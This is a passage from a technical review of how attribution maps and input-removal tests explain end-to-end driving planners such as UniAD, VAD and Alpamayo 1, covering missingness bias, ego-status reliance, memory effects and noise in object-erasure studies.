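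Insertion − Deletion = (1/N) Σ_r [(1 − k_r/D) − (1 − h_r/D)] = (1/(N·D)) Σ_r (h_r − k_r) = (1/(N·D)) Σ_r F(S_r)

Yang and colleagues define the best ranking as the one that maximises the last sum. Under these assumptions, the test result is therefore the search objective divided by a constant.

Using other weights or another formula would make the match less close, but the test would still add no new evidence. While building the ranking, the search already runs the planner with the first r regions visible and with the first r regions hidden, for every r. The distances saved from those runs are enough to draw both curves without running the planner again.

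The two-stage search covers 69 to 79 per cent of the gap between RISE and EAGLE on this combined measure (insertion minus deletion), including for UniAD. The claim that it is closer to EAGLE therefore holds for the quantity the search optimises, but not for UniAD on insertion alone.

In their June 2026 paper, Gu and colleagues describe search-based attribution as closely aligned with insertion and deletion, and they count this as a strength. That makes sense if the aim is to find the best ranking under a given mask, but the alignment is a problem when the same score is also used as evidence that the map is right.

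A smaller driving study, *Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024), has the same difficulty. It compared four attribution methods on three networks that predict whether the car can accelerate, steer left or steer right. Three of the methods use gradients, and the fourth masks one object at a time. The researchers then masked the highest-ranked parts of each image and measured how well the networks could still predict. Object masking did best on all three networks. On one of them, its area under the resulting curve was 30.94, against 32.01 for the best gradient method (lower is better). The researchers note that object masking ranks objects by the change that masking causes, which is also what the test measures.

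If a ranking of image regions gets an insertion score of 0.876, a small part of the images is enough to recover most of UniAD's trajectory when the rest is replaced with the filler colour. This finding is specific to that filler and those regions. The scores also rank the methods by how well they search, with EAGLE first.

A more thorough search may even make a map worse. Petsiuk and colleagues warn that a classifier can label an oval region on a plain canvas "balloon", whatever the region contains. A planner may have similar weaknesses, for example if two slanted patches on a grey background happen to look like lane edges. A thorough search is more likely to find such accidental shapes because they raise its score, and they then raise the insertion score as well. Some of EAGLE's lead over the two-stage search could come from this effect, and the published results don't rule this out.

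### Reactions to the mask itself

Both tests assume that hiding a region only takes information away. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) showed in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* that this assumption can fail badly. They blacked out small square patches in ordinary photographs and ran ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on the results. Its predictions shifted towards classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", as if it were classifying the pattern of black squares. This happened even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the image was black, the predictions had little to do with the photograph. They call this effect missingness bias.

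The bias also affected attribution maps. LIME switches image regions on and off and scores them by their effect. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours filling the switched-off regions. For ResNet-50, the top regions found with two different colours agreed little more than two random lists would.

They then removed the top-ranked regions step by step, much as in the deletion test, using four rankings. Three came from LIME, applied to ResNet-50, to a copy trained from a different random start, and to another type of network. The fourth was random. All four changed ResNet-50's predictions at about the same rate. When a model is this sensitive to masking, a deletion test can't distinguish a careful map from a random one.

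Vision transformers can avoid this problem because they process an image as a set of patches, called tokens, which an experimenter can leave out instead of painting over. When Jain and colleagues did this with a small transformer, the transformer's own LIME ranking clearly beat the other three. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows similar cases, in which transformers still classify an image correctly after tokens are dropped, while ResNet-50 gives a plausible but wrong answer for the masked version.

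A planner with a convolutional image encoder has no tokens to drop. Using a transformer doesn't help if the experimenter still blacks out image patches instead of dropping their tokens. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* that a transformer can correctly detect a tumour in a brain scan, then classify the scan as healthy when they black out irrelevant parts and leave the tumour visible.

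Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often a model predicts each class on normal images and on randomly masked ones. A planner outputs trajectories instead of classes, so an experimenter could compare their average length and sideways offset. If hiding a random tenth of the regions shortens the trajectory by two metres in every kind of scene, the planner is probably responding to the masks themselves. Random masks also hide information the planner uses, so it makes sense to repeat the comparison, masking only regions that the map ranks near the bottom.

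According to Sridhar and colleagues, the bias grows as more of the input is hidden. It should therefore be worst at the start of the insertion curve and the end of the deletion curve. This is a bigger problem for insertion, because most of the insertion area depends on how quickly the score rises at the start.

The simplest remedy is to change the filler. In the original insertion test, Petsiuk and colleagues started from a blurred image instead of a plain one, which raised the scores of every method they tested. They kept a constant colour for deletion because a good classifier can often work out what a small blurred patch contained.

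Retraining is a more thorough remedy. In 2018, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which blacks out the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, retrains the model on the altered images and measures how much accuracy it loses. Images with blacked-out pixels are then part of the model's training data, so they are no longer unfamiliar inputs. Jain and colleagues confirmed that a ResNet trained on images with half their patches missing was much less likely to change its prediction when they hid irrelevant patches.

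Retraining a planner after removing part of its input can hide which part the original planner relied on. If a car appears in two overlapping camera views and the experimenter removes one, a retrained planner can learn to use the other. The test would then show that the images contain a substitute for the removed view, but not which view the original planner used. Training a new planner for every attribution method also takes a lot of compute.

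Sridhar and colleagues suggest a correction that needs less compute, called MCal. It leaves the model unchanged and applies a linear step to its output z, giving z′ = Wz + b. They fit W and b so that predictions on masked inputs match those on the full inputs as closely as possible. On medical images, text and tables, MCal reduced the bias about as well as more compute-intensive methods, and sometimes better. They recommend fitting a separate correction for each fraction of the input that is masked.

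A similar correction could work for a trajectory. With twelve coordinates, W and b contain only 156 numbers in total. But the correction is trained to restore the original output even when a mask has hidden the decisive evidence, so it could remove some of the real effect along with the bias. The resulting map would also describe the planner with its correction, rather than the uncorrected planner that drives the car.

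### Maps that look right and are wrong

A heatmap that highlights the pedestrian, the car ahead and the lane markings can look convincing even if it reveals little about what the model has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, one layer after another, starting at the output. This erased everything the networks had learned, so their attribution maps should have changed completely. For some gradient-based methods, such as Guided Backpropagation, the maps hardly changed and still traced the outlines of objects, much as an edge detector would. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change.

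Most edges in a road scene come from vehicles, people, kerbs and lane lines. An edge detector would therefore produce a plausible heatmap for any planner, even one that doesn't use its camera images.

The driving study by Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues contains some direct evidence. Besides the masking test, they asked five licensed drivers to rate the maps from 1 to 5 for how convincing they were:

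| Network | Method | Drivers' rating (higher is better) | Masking test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN-18 | Grad-CAM | 3.25 | 41.10 |
| LRCN-18 | Integrated Gradients | 3.31 | 32.01 |
| LRCN-18 | Plain gradients | 3.43 | 44.27 |
| LRCN-50 | Grad-CAM | 2.91 | 47.30 |
| LRCN-50 | Integrated Gradients | 2.74 | 42.18 |
| LRCN-50 | Plain gradients | 2.99 | 46.37 |
| 3D-CNN | Grad-CAM | 3.20 | 38.64 |
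| 3D-CNN | Integrated Gradients | 3.17 | 38.97 |
| 3D-CNN | Plain gradients | 3.24 | 39.37 |

Among these three methods, drivers rated plain gradients highest on every network. In the masking test, plain gradients came last on two networks and second to last on the other. The drivers' preferences did not predict the test results, though the ratings were close, the panel had only five people, and the masking test may suffer from missingness bias. Plain gradients also passed the test of Adebayo and colleagues, so passing that test doesn't establish that a map is faithful.

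Gradients measure only how the output responds to tiny changes in the input, so they can miss decisive evidence once the output has levelled off. For example, if a pedestrian is so clearly visible that the planner already outputs a stop, making the pedestrian slightly fainter may not change the trajectory.

Attention maps can mislead because they show only the attention weights, not the size of the feature vectors being weighted. An attention layer multiplies each vector by its weight and adds up the results, so a large weight on a small vector may contribute very little. For example, a patch with weight 0.9 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes 0.09. A patch with weight 0.1 and a vector of length 5 contributes 0.5, over five times as much, but the attention map shows it as one-ninth as important. Later layers can also discard or cancel either contribution.

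Researchers sometimes skip the test. *CROCODILE* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) trains image encoders for driving networks to preserve the features of objects. It describes the networks' attention masks as faithful explanations and evaluates them by drivers' ratings and by the share of the map's total importance that falls inside objects. Neither measure involves changing the image to see whether the prediction changes, so a network could score well on both even if its decisions depended on the road surface.

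### Five checks for a planner's map

The following checks are ordered roughly from least to most compute. The first check needs only a few dozen planner runs per ranking, because twenty points are enough to draw an insertion or deletion curve.

1. Compare the map with random rankings. Draw insertion and deletion curves for ten random orders of the same regions, which takes about 400 runs, or under four minutes for UniAD. If the map does no better, either the planner is reacting mainly to the mask, the images barely affect this plan, or the evidence is so redundant that almost any set of regions will do. The distance D rules the second explanation in or out. It is also worth trying a map from a different planner, as Jain and colleagues did with classifiers. If GenAD's ranking works as well as UniAD's own, the map says more about the scene than about UniAD.

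2. Test the map with a second type of mask. Keep the ranking from the original filler, but draw the curves with blurred regions or realistic background instead. This breaks the circularity, since the search never optimised for the new filler. If the score falls to the level of a random ranking, the map describes how the planner responds to the first filler. A further search with the new filler shows which regions survive. Two top-20 lists that share ten regions have an overlap of 0.33 (shared regions divided by all regions on either list). With 300 regions, two random lists would have an overlap of about 0.03.

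3. Change the region boundaries. Divide the images again with shifted or smaller patches, repeat the search, and compare the maps pixel by pixel. If a high score moves from a cyclist to the wall behind her, the original patch probably contained both, and the map can't separate them. Only the larger area that scores highly in both versions is safe to report.

4. Randomise the planner's weights. Start with the planning module, continue towards the image encoder, and make a new map at each stage. A masking method uses only the planner's output, so its map should change. If it doesn't, the scores probably follow how strongly each region contrasts with the filler, because even an untrained network will respond more when a white van turns black than when a dark hedge does. Report D for each stage too. A randomised planner may output almost the same trajectory whatever the images contain, in which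 case its map is noise scaled up to full colour.

5. Compare adjacent frames. Make a map for the next moment, half a second later, and match the regions by object, since the objects will have moved in the image. Restore the correct memory for each frame before masking. If the important object changes while the scene and the plan stay the same, the ranking may be choosing by chance between two sources that can replace each other. Storing sufficiency and necessity separately helps to identify this. The planner may also have genuinely switched to other evidence, so a failure here is a reason to look closer, not to discard the map. A pass is weak evidence as well. A map that always marks the road ahead would be perfectly stable, and Jiao and colleagues warn that two matching maps don't prove that the model used the same evidence both times.

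## Speed, route command and past frames: inputs that an image map leaves out

An attribution map divides credit among pixels only. The planner's full input consists of the images x, the ego status e, the route command c and the stored past h, so a complete description of the trajectory is ŷ = P(x, e, c, h). Masking changes x and keeps the other three as they were. The whole map therefore explains a single difference:

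P(x, e, c, h) − P(blank, e, c, h)

The length of this difference, D, determines the map's total. The second term is the trajectory the planner outputs with blank images. Speed, command and memory shape that trajectory, but the map leaves out their effect on it.

If D is small because the planner mostly extrapolates from the car's speed, the normalised map looks as complete as the map of a planner that would stop without its cameras.

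### Blank images and altered speeds in VAD

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the released version of VAD on nuScenes after changing either its images or its speed input. VAD is a camera planner whose planning module also receives ego status. The errors below are average distances from the recorded human path.

| Change to the input | Error (m) | Collision rate (%) | Kerb collision rate (%) |
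|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.33 | 2.47 |
| All images blank | 0.46 | 0.54 | 3.71 |
| Speed halved | 3.19 | 1.71 | 2.83 |
| Speed raised by half | 3.20 | 3.08 | 7.01 |
| Speed set to zero | 6.16 | 7.98 | 1.23 |

When the planner VAD was given blank images, its scores for detecting objects and mapping the road fell to zero, but its planning error rose by only 0.09 metres. Halving the speed input raised the error by 2.8 metres.

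The speed results are close to what simple extrapolation would produce. When given a speed of zero, VAD planned almost no movement, so its error of 6.16 metres is roughly the average distance from the car to the recorded positions. A planner that multiplied speed by time would cover half that distance if given half the true speed, for an error of about 3.08 metres, compared with VAD's 3.19 metres.

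As with BridgeAD's errors, these distances from the human path only give bounds on how far the plan itself moved. By the triangle inequality, blanking the images moved it by between 0.09 and 0.83 metres on average, and halving the speed by between 2.82 and 3.56 metres. Halving the speed therefore moved the plan more than three times as far as blanking the images.

The images still mattered for safety. Without them, the collision rate rose by about 60 per cent and the rate of hitting kerbs rose by half. The displacement error supports the conclusion that planning was largely unaffected better than these two rates do.

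Li, Yu and colleagues also trained Ego-MLP, a small network that receives speed, acceleration, yaw angle and the route command but no images. Its average error was 0.35 metres, slightly lower than VAD's. They attribute this to the nuScenes dataset, 73.9 per cent of which is straight driving, where keeping the current speed and direction is usually enough.

Ego status can also reach a planner indirectly. The released UniAD doesn't feed it to the planning module, but does use it to build the top-down grid. Removing that input raised UniAD's error from 0.66 to 1.03 metres. Yang and colleagues used publicly released weights for their attribution maps, so their UniAD presumably had this input too, and the maps could not show its influence.

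Ego status may also change a heatmap of internal features. Li, Yu and colleagues built a simple planner with and without ego status. The top-down features were most active ahead of the car in the version without it, whereas the version with it showed activity close around the car and often behind it. The researchers suspect that the version with ego status had learned almost nothing useful from the images. Someone looking only at its heatmap might conclude that the planner was using the traffic behind the car.

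### Newer planners and benchmarks

VAD's results don't carry over to every later planner. BridgeAD, which has no ego status input, made far larger errors when its images were blank. Newer benchmarks also make it harder to score well by extrapolating speed. NAVSIM, for example, leaves out scenes that a constant-velocity plan solves easily.

*Driving on Memory* (Löwens, Funke and Condurache, 2026) measured how much NAVSIM scores depend on the images. A constant-velocity plan scored 20.7 out of 100, and a small network given only ego status scored 66.4. The planner DrivoR scored 93.7 with its cameras and 72.9 without them, so the images added about 21 points.

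The researchers then replaced DrivoR's live images with features stored during earlier drives at the same location, and fine-tuned the planner to use them. These features describe the road layout and typical conditions there, but not the current traffic or the state of the traffic lights. The planner scored 91.1, recovering 87 per cent of the loss. It drove more cautiously, and the main drawback was slower progress. On two closed-loop benchmarks, Bench2Drive and RealEngine, the same replacement caused much larger drops.

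This finding is mainly about NAVSIM. It shows that a high score there is weak evidence that a planner relies on current traffic. Löwens and colleagues fine-tuned the planner on the stored features, so its score doesn't measure how much the original DrivoR relies on current traffic.

They also examined scenes where the planner stopped for a red light or a crosswalk without any current images. In most of them, the ego status already showed that the car was braking. In recorded data, the car's speed and acceleration reflect the human driver's reaction to the scene. Hiding the red light may therefore barely change the plan, and the map then assigns the light little importance even though the car was braking because of it.

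A planner needs to know the car's speed to output a trajectory the car can follow, so depending on ego status isn't a fault in itself. *DriveMLP* (2026) suggests that the effect of ego status depends on how a planner learns. On the nuPlan benchmark, adding ego status lowered the closed-loop score of a transformer trained to imitate recorded driving from 61.25 to 54.76, but raised the score of a small network trained by reinforcement learning in closed loop from 78.79 to 90.38. The paper suggests that the transformer learned spurious correlations with ego status, while closed-loop training taught the small network how speed and planning decisions affect each other.

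Papers on new planners don't always include a test without images. Lu and colleagues list a version of S2Planner that takes only ego status as input among the experiments still needed. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) perturbs the speed on nuScenes and also tests reliance on ego status on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. In *MAP* (2025), switching off the outputs of individual modules in a baseline planner made planning only marginally worse. The paper suggests that the baseline may not have used those outputs well.

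### Ego speed and error on three planners

Yang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the car's speed and planning error, as one of the scene controls in their risk study. Rank correlation compares the order of the moments by speed with their order by error. A value of 1 means the two orders agree perfectly, and 0 means speed and error have no overall tendency to rise or fall together.

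| Planner | Rank correlation of speed with ADE | AUROC of speed for collisions |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.399 | 0.509 |
| BridgeAD | 0.061 | 0.590 |
| GenAD | 0.007 | 0.648 |

The last column shows how well speed separates moments with a predicted collision from those without, where 0.5 is chance level. The planners rank in the reverse of their order for displacement error. Speed is most closely tied to displacement error on UniAD, but it is close to chance at separating UniAD's predicted collisions from other moments.

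Yang and colleagues didn't test how UniAD's plan changes when the speed input changes, so 0.399 doesn't measure how much UniAD relies on speed. They note that the figure fits earlier criticism of planners that use ego status, but they explicitly don't present it as a claim about UniAD.

A planner's error can be uncorrelated with speed even when the planner relies completely on its speed input. For example, an invented planner copies the measured speed exactly and extrapolates it. Whenever the human driver brakes at 1 metre per second squared, the planner's average error over six waypoints is 1.9 metres, whether the car started at 5 or 15 metres per second. If human braking doesn't depend on speed, the correlation between speed and error is therefore zero.

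Planner B estimates speed from the images and always overestimates it by 10 per cent. When the human driver keeps a constant speed, B's average error is 0.9 metres at 5 metres per second and 2.6 metres at 15. The error correlates perfectly with speed, even though B has no speed input.

Higher speeds should inflate displacement error for all three planners, since they ran on the same moments, so this effect alone can't explain why UniAD stands out. The values are also published without their signs, so for BridgeAD and GenAD they don't show whether faster driving went with larger or smaller errors.

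Displacement error can also miss a change in what a planner uses. *CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested SparseDrive by suppressing objects that could not physically affect the car. This changed the standard error measures by less than 0.1 metres, although in some frames one of these objects had moved the plan as much as an object that did matter.

### Removing and editing one input at a time

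In *Exploring the Causality of End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Li, Li and colleagues set their planner's inputs to zero one at a time and let it drive. The planner receives an unusually long list of inputs from the CARLA simulator, including the state of the traffic lights. They had randomly masked some inputs during training, so missing values were not entirely new to the network.

| Input set to zero | Driving score | Route completed (%) |
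|---|---|---|
| None | 95.30 | 99.26 |
| Lane-level route | 20.64 | 29.03 |
| Target point | 32.64 | 47.47 |
| Traffic-light state | 49.74 | 81.60 |
| Top-down camera and LiDAR features | 51.66 | 80.82 |
| Current speed | 88.61 | 93.36 |
| Past speeds | 93.92 | 99.59 |
| Map | 94.55 | 99.78 |
| Obstacle list | 94.86 | 98.43 |
| Stop signs | 94.91 | 99.25 |
| Route command | 96.61 | 99.11 |

The two most important inputs were the route and the target point, neither of which is an image. The traffic-light state mattered slightly more than all the camera and LiDAR features together. An image map for this planner might attribute almost nothing to the visible traffic light, because the planner receives the light's colour as a separate input.

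Differences of about a point are probably noise. The baseline scores match those the paper reports for a set of 32 routes of only 70 metres each. The command looks dispensable here mainly because the route and target point contain the same information in more detail. In most nuScenes planners, the command is the only route information, so the result doesn't apply to them.

The researchers then edited inputs instead of removing them. With the speed input fixed at zero, the planned waypoints bunched together and the car crept forward. With it fixed at 10 metres per second, the car accelerated but still steered around obstacles. The speed input thus had a large effect, but the planner still used other inputs. Changing a green light to red made the car brake before the stop line.

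Editing the route or the target point alone had little effect on the car's behaviour. When the researchers changed both so that they agreed with each other, the car followed them, even in the wrong direction or towards the edge of the road. Testing the two inputs separately would not have revealed this effect.

Swapping the route command is the simplest of these edits for a nuScenes planner. In SparseDrive, the swap can change the planned trajectory substantially without changing any image features, because the planner discards candidate trajectories that don't fit the command.

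*Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests whether planners follow alternative commands. A new training loss raised the paper's controllability score by 21.7 points but the ordinary NAVSIM score by only 0.6. The two figures come from models with different sensors, so they aren't strictly comparable. They still suggest that a planner can score well on the usual test while largely ignoring the command.

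### Evidence from earlier frames

Because masking the current frame leaves the planner's memory intact, a region can look unimportant when the planner has already used it. Suppose a planned trajectory ends 20 metres ahead because it leaves room for a cyclist who has been visible for two seconds:

| Test | End of the plan (metres ahead) |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 20 |
| Cyclist hidden in the current frame | 20.5 |
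| Cyclist hidden in every frame | 24 |
| Memory cleared, cyclist visible | 18 |
| Memory cleared, cyclist hidden in the current frame | 23 |

An ordinary attribution map measures the effect of the latest image of the cyclist, which is the half-metre change in the second row. Her full effect is 4 metres, most of it through memory. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who wants to know whether the planner responds to cyclists needs the 4-metre figure.

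To measure the full effect, the experimenter must go back to a frame before the cyclist appeared, hide her in every frame and run the planner forward to the present. Superpixels don't match from one image to the next, so the experimenter needs a tracked outline of the cyclist. The planner may also store the moving grey patch that hides her and treat it as an object. If the human driver slowed down for the cyclist, the recorded speed still reflects that reaction.

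Going back as many frames as the memory holds isn't always enough. The planner by Li, Li and colleagues blends each new frame with the stored ones and puts the result back into memory, so each stored frame contains traces of older frames. These traces may remain after the original frames have been dropped. Starting at the beginning of the recording avoids this problem.

Clearing the memory is simpler, but it removes much more than the cyclist. The planner also loses what it stored about objects now out of sight and the speeds of other road users. SparseDrive loses its own speed estimate too, because that comes from the previous frame. The planner has at least encountered an empty memory before, but rarely, since this normally occurs only at the start of each nuScenes scene, or in about one of every forty annotated moments.

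In the example, the cyclist contributed 4 metres to the actual plan, but a test that clears the memory first gives different figures. Clearing the memory alone moves the plan by 2 metres. Hiding the cyclist as well puts the plan 5 metres from the cleared-memory plan, or 3 metres from the original. The 5-metre effect describes a planner that has just been switched on, and the 3-metre effect mixes the loss of the cyclist with the loss of everything else in memory.

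There seems to be no published comparison of these two methods on a camera planner. Hiding the object throughout the history is better for questions about one object, while clearing the memory is more useful for measuring how much the planner depends on the past in general.

Li, Yu and colleagues offer a little evidence on the second question. Adding four past frames reduced their simple planner's average error from 0.57 to 0.55 metres and its collision rate from 0.73 to 0.59 per cent. But they trained the two versions separately, so the one without past frames could learn to plan without them. A planner trained with past frames might do much worse if they were removed.

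### A joint test of all four inputs

A short test can show how much of the plan an image map leaves unexplained. The experimenter blanks all the cameras, changes the speed, swaps the command and clears the memory, each alone and then in every combination. Four inputs with two settings each give 16 runs, which take about 9 seconds at UniAD's speed, far less time than computing the map takes. Every run must start from the same saved memory unless the test clears it.

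The results below are invented and describe two planners in a car travelling at 10 metres per second. Each number is the average distance between the new waypoints and the original ones.

| Change | Planner A (m) | Planner B (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Blank all cameras | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Clear memory | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Blank all cameras and clear memory | 0.4 | 5.0 |
| Halve speed | 8.5 | 2.0 |
| Swap command | 0.1 | 0.2 |
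| All four changes | 8.6 | 6.1 |

Blanking the cameras moves both plans equally far, so their image maps could look the same. Planner A mostly extrapolates from its speed, and its plan would hardly change without cameras. Planner B depends heavily on what the cameras recorded, but its memory can fill in for one missing frame. This difference shows up only in the combined test of images and memory, because each can replace the other, as two overlapping camera views can.

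A planner that only extrapolated its current speed would move its waypoints by an average of 1.75 metres for every metre per second of change in speed, because waypoints half a second apart over three seconds are on average 1.75 seconds ahead. Halving a speed of 10 metres per second should therefore move the plan by 8.75 metres, very close to planner A's 8.5.

Halving the speed input contradicts the images and the stored frames, which may cause an unusual response. It helps to try a 10 per cent change too and check whether the effect shrinks in proportion. The experimenter also has to change every other input that reveals the speed. S2Planner, for example, also receives recent positions, so the true speed would be easy to recover from them if only the speed input were changed.

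Testing the route command requires a road where the planner could follow either command. On a straight road with no side streets, a planner that ignores "turn left" may be behaving sensibly, so a small effect there is little evidence that it ignores commands in general. At a junction, the same small effect would suggest that the planner ignores the command. Splitting each change in the planned trajectory into sideways and lengthways parts makes it easier to detect whether the planner responds, because a new command should mainly move the trajectory sideways.

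The results should appear beside the image map for the same moment, in metres. Averages over a whole dataset should be reported separately for straight driving and turns. Only 13 per cent of scenes in the data that Li, Yu and colleagues examined were turns, so an average over all scenes would mostly describe straight driving, where the current speed already predicts much of the path. When they also trained their simple planner to map the road, its collision rate fell from 2.25 to 0.78 per cent in turns but rose from 0.40 to 0.91 per cent on straight roads.

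## Removing whole objects and separating justified from spurious reliance

An engineer investigating a planner usually asks about an object, such as a cyclist or a traffic light, rather than a patch of pixels. A region map only partly helps, because superpixels don't always follow the outlines of objects. Removing the whole object and rerunning the planner is more direct. But even a perfect removal test shows only that the planner responds to the object, and deciding whether it should respond requires information from outside the planner.

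### Erasing one object at a time

In July 2026, Panda and colleagues described such a test of the driving model Alpamayo 1 in *What Do They See?*. They took 210 front-camera frames from nuScenes, one per scene, and chose the frame with the most detected objects each time. The test has four steps:

1. A detector finds the objects in the frame, and a second network traces their outlines.
2. An image generator erases one object and fills the gap with plausible background. This technique is called inpainting.
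3. Alpamayo 1 runs on the original image and on the edited one, and draws several random sample trajectories for each.
4. Averaging the samples gives one mean trajectory per image.

The shift is the average distance between the two mean trajectories, calculated like ADE but without the human path.

Repeating this for every object took 3,062 edited images, about 15 per frame.

Inpainting largely avoids the unnatural images that flat fillers produce, but it can introduce other errors. When a van is removed, the generator must fill in what was behind it, and it may leave the van's shadow on the road. Panda and colleagues report no ratings of their edits. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* describes a more careful procedure, in which five people rated three inpainting tools on a five-point scale. The best tool averaged 4.61,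 against 3.65 and 3.40 for the others, and its main advantage was that it also removed shadows, reflections and glare. The researchers then discarded edits that still showed signs of the removed object, such as the red glow of a missing car's tail lights.

Panda and colleagues also simplified the model's input by setting every camera except the front one to zero and supplying a single still image, so the erased object couldn't appear in another camera view or an earlier frame. However, the model then receives far less information than in normal use, so it may respond to objects differently. The coupling study kept the normal input and erased each object from every camera view and frame in which it appeared. For Alpamayo-R1, this required 1,403 outlines for 164 objects. In both studies the model still received the car's recent motion, which can reflect the human driver's reaction to the erased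 object.

The coupling study removed only objects that the model's written reasoning gave as a cause. The reasoning generated after the removal never described the erased object as still present, but the trajectory did not always follow this new reasoning. In one scene, Alpamayo-1.5's original reasoning was to nudge right because of a stopped truck. With an object erased, the reasoning changed to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, but the trajectory stayed about the same.

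### Shifts by class, signal colour and size

The results of Panda and colleagues differ by class, though the shifts within each class vary widely:

| Class | Objects | Average shift (m) | Middle half of the shifts (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 47 | 0.663 | 0.085 to 0.763 |
| Fire hydrant | 17 | 0.540 | 0.117 to 1.003 |
| Truck | 183 | 0.505 | 0.089 to 0.703 |
| Traffic light | 531 | 0.482 | 0.071 to 0.624 |
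| Person | 604 | 0.458 | 0.059 to 0.643 |
| Bicycle | 28 | 0.399 | 0.059 to 0.565 |
| Car | 1,566 | 0.348 | 0.054 to 0.393 |
| Umbrella | 20 | 0.284 | 0.029 to 0.316 |

A few large shifts account for much of each average. Erasing one particular car moved the plan by 7.8 metres, while a quarter of the car removals moved it by about 5 centimetres or less. The second-place ranking of fire hydrants is unreliable because, with only 17 hydrants and such widely varying shifts, their average could easily be off by more than 0.1 metres. The ranking would be alarming if it held up in a larger sample.

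Traffic lights had a larger average effect than cars, although they are much smaller in the image. An automatic pixel check determined the colour of only 119 of the 531 lights. Among those, erasing a red light moved the plan by 0.758 metres on average, compared with 0.229 metres for a green one. This is consistent with a planner that stops for red lights, but confirming that behaviour would require a signed measure, such as the change in distance covered.

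The comparison has two other weaknesses. Junctions often have several lights showing the same colour, so erasing one of them can understate how much the planner relies on the signal. The sample trajectories may also vary more at a red light, with the car staying stopped in some and setting off in others. Erasing anything in the frame would then produce a larger shift. Comparing the shift from erasing the red light with the shifts from erasing other objects in the same frame would test for this second problem.

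Erasing larger objects tended to cause larger shifts, with a rank correlation of 0.22. The most influential object in a frame covered 38,706 pixels on average. The second most influential averaged 13,932, and those ranked below fifth averaged fewer than 5,000. Large objects are often close to the car, which is a good reason to respond to them. But erasing a large object also replaces more of the image with invented content, and the planner may be responding to that. The result for traffic lights suggests that size doesn't fully explain the shifts.

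### How much of the shift is noise

Panda and colleagues ran the whole test with three random seeds, which change the sample trajectories but not the images. Only 5.7 per cent of objects kept their exact rank in all three runs, and 39.7 per cent of the top-three objects stayed in the top three. On average, an object's best and worst ranks were 4.7 places apart.

The rankings were still far from random. If three runs put 15 objects in random order, an object would keep the same rank in all three 0.4 per cent of the time, and a top-three object would stay in the top three in both other runs 4 per cent of the time. An object's best and worst ranks would be about 7.5 places apart. The test therefore detects real differences between objects, but a single run isn't enough to identify the most important one.

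Panda and colleagues conclude that the model rarely relies on a single object. Sampling noise could also explain the instability. Suppose the sample trajectories for one image scatter along the road with a standard deviation of 1 metre, and each mean trajectory averages 16 of them. Two independent runs on the same unedited image would then differ by about 0.28 metres on average, as much as the average shift from removing umbrellas. Using the same random draws for the original and edited images, as with GenAD, would reduce this noise. The paper reports neither the number of samples nor the shift between two runs with nothing removed, so the noise level is unknown.

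Averaging over many objects doesn't remove this noise, because a distance is never negative, so even a class with no effect on the planner would get a positive average shift. The difference between the average shifts for buses and umbrellas is therefore more informative than either average alone, provided that the noise is similar in the frames where they appear.

The experimenter could add two controls with little effort. Running the original image again with a new seed would measure the sampling noise. Inpainting an empty patch of road with the same size and shape as the object would measure that noise plus the effect of the editing.

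Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, include a control of this kind. They removed objects one at a time in more than 80,000 simulated scenes driven by PlanT 2.0, a planner that receives a list of objects instead of images. This makes removal clean, since it only requires deleting an entry. The order of the list shouldn't matter, but shuffling it changes PlanT's output slightly. They measured these changes and set a noise floor at the 99th percentile, which was 2.0 metres per second for the planned speed and 1.5 metres for the planned path. An object's relevance is then

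R = max(change in speed / 2.0, shift in path / 1.5)

and the object counts as relevant only if R is above 1. This is strict, because an object that slows the car by 1.5 metres per second doesn't count. But it makes it unlikely that noise alone will pass for reliance.

They then used the removal results to check attention weights. Attention identified the relevant objects well on straight roads with one lane in each direction, but was less accurate on multi-lane roads and at intersections. Lowering the threshold to catch more relevant objects caused many more false alarms.

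The lack of a noise level also affects other findings about Alpamayo 1. In 70.5 per cent of frames, the top object's shift was more than two standard deviations above the frame's average, which Panda and colleagues take to mean that one object typically has a disproportionate influence. But the largest of 15 values normally stands out. If the shifts followed an exponential distribution, a common pattern in which small values are frequent and large ones rare, the largest would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, close to the reported average of 2.43.

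The strangest rankings could be real faults, or they could be chance, since some object has to come first even if none matters. In one frame the most influential object was a tennis racket, and in another case a pedestrian who had already crossed ranked above one stepping into the car's path. An object picked at random would rank first 6.9 per cent of the time. Buses did so in 19.1 per cent of their appearances and trucks in 16.4 per cent, but cars in only 5.0 per cent.

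Panda and colleagues also measured how erasing an object changed the features that the model passes to its trajectory generator. In about 17 per cent of cases, the features barely changed although the output changed substantially. The researchers suggest that these "silent" objects influence the trajectory by a route their probes can't detect, but sampling noise in the generator would produce much the same pattern.

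### Removals that improve the match with the human driver

In 1,468 of 2,975 removals (49.3 per cent), the model's best sample trajectory moved closer to the recorded human path. Panda and colleagues read this as a sign that the model isn't simply tracking the most safety-critical object.

The figure is also almost exactly what random changes would produce, since they would reduce the error about half the time. With 2,975 independent removals, chance would usually give between 48 and 52 per cent. The measure is also noisy because it uses only the sample closest to the human path, so a single sample that happens to land near that path can change the result.

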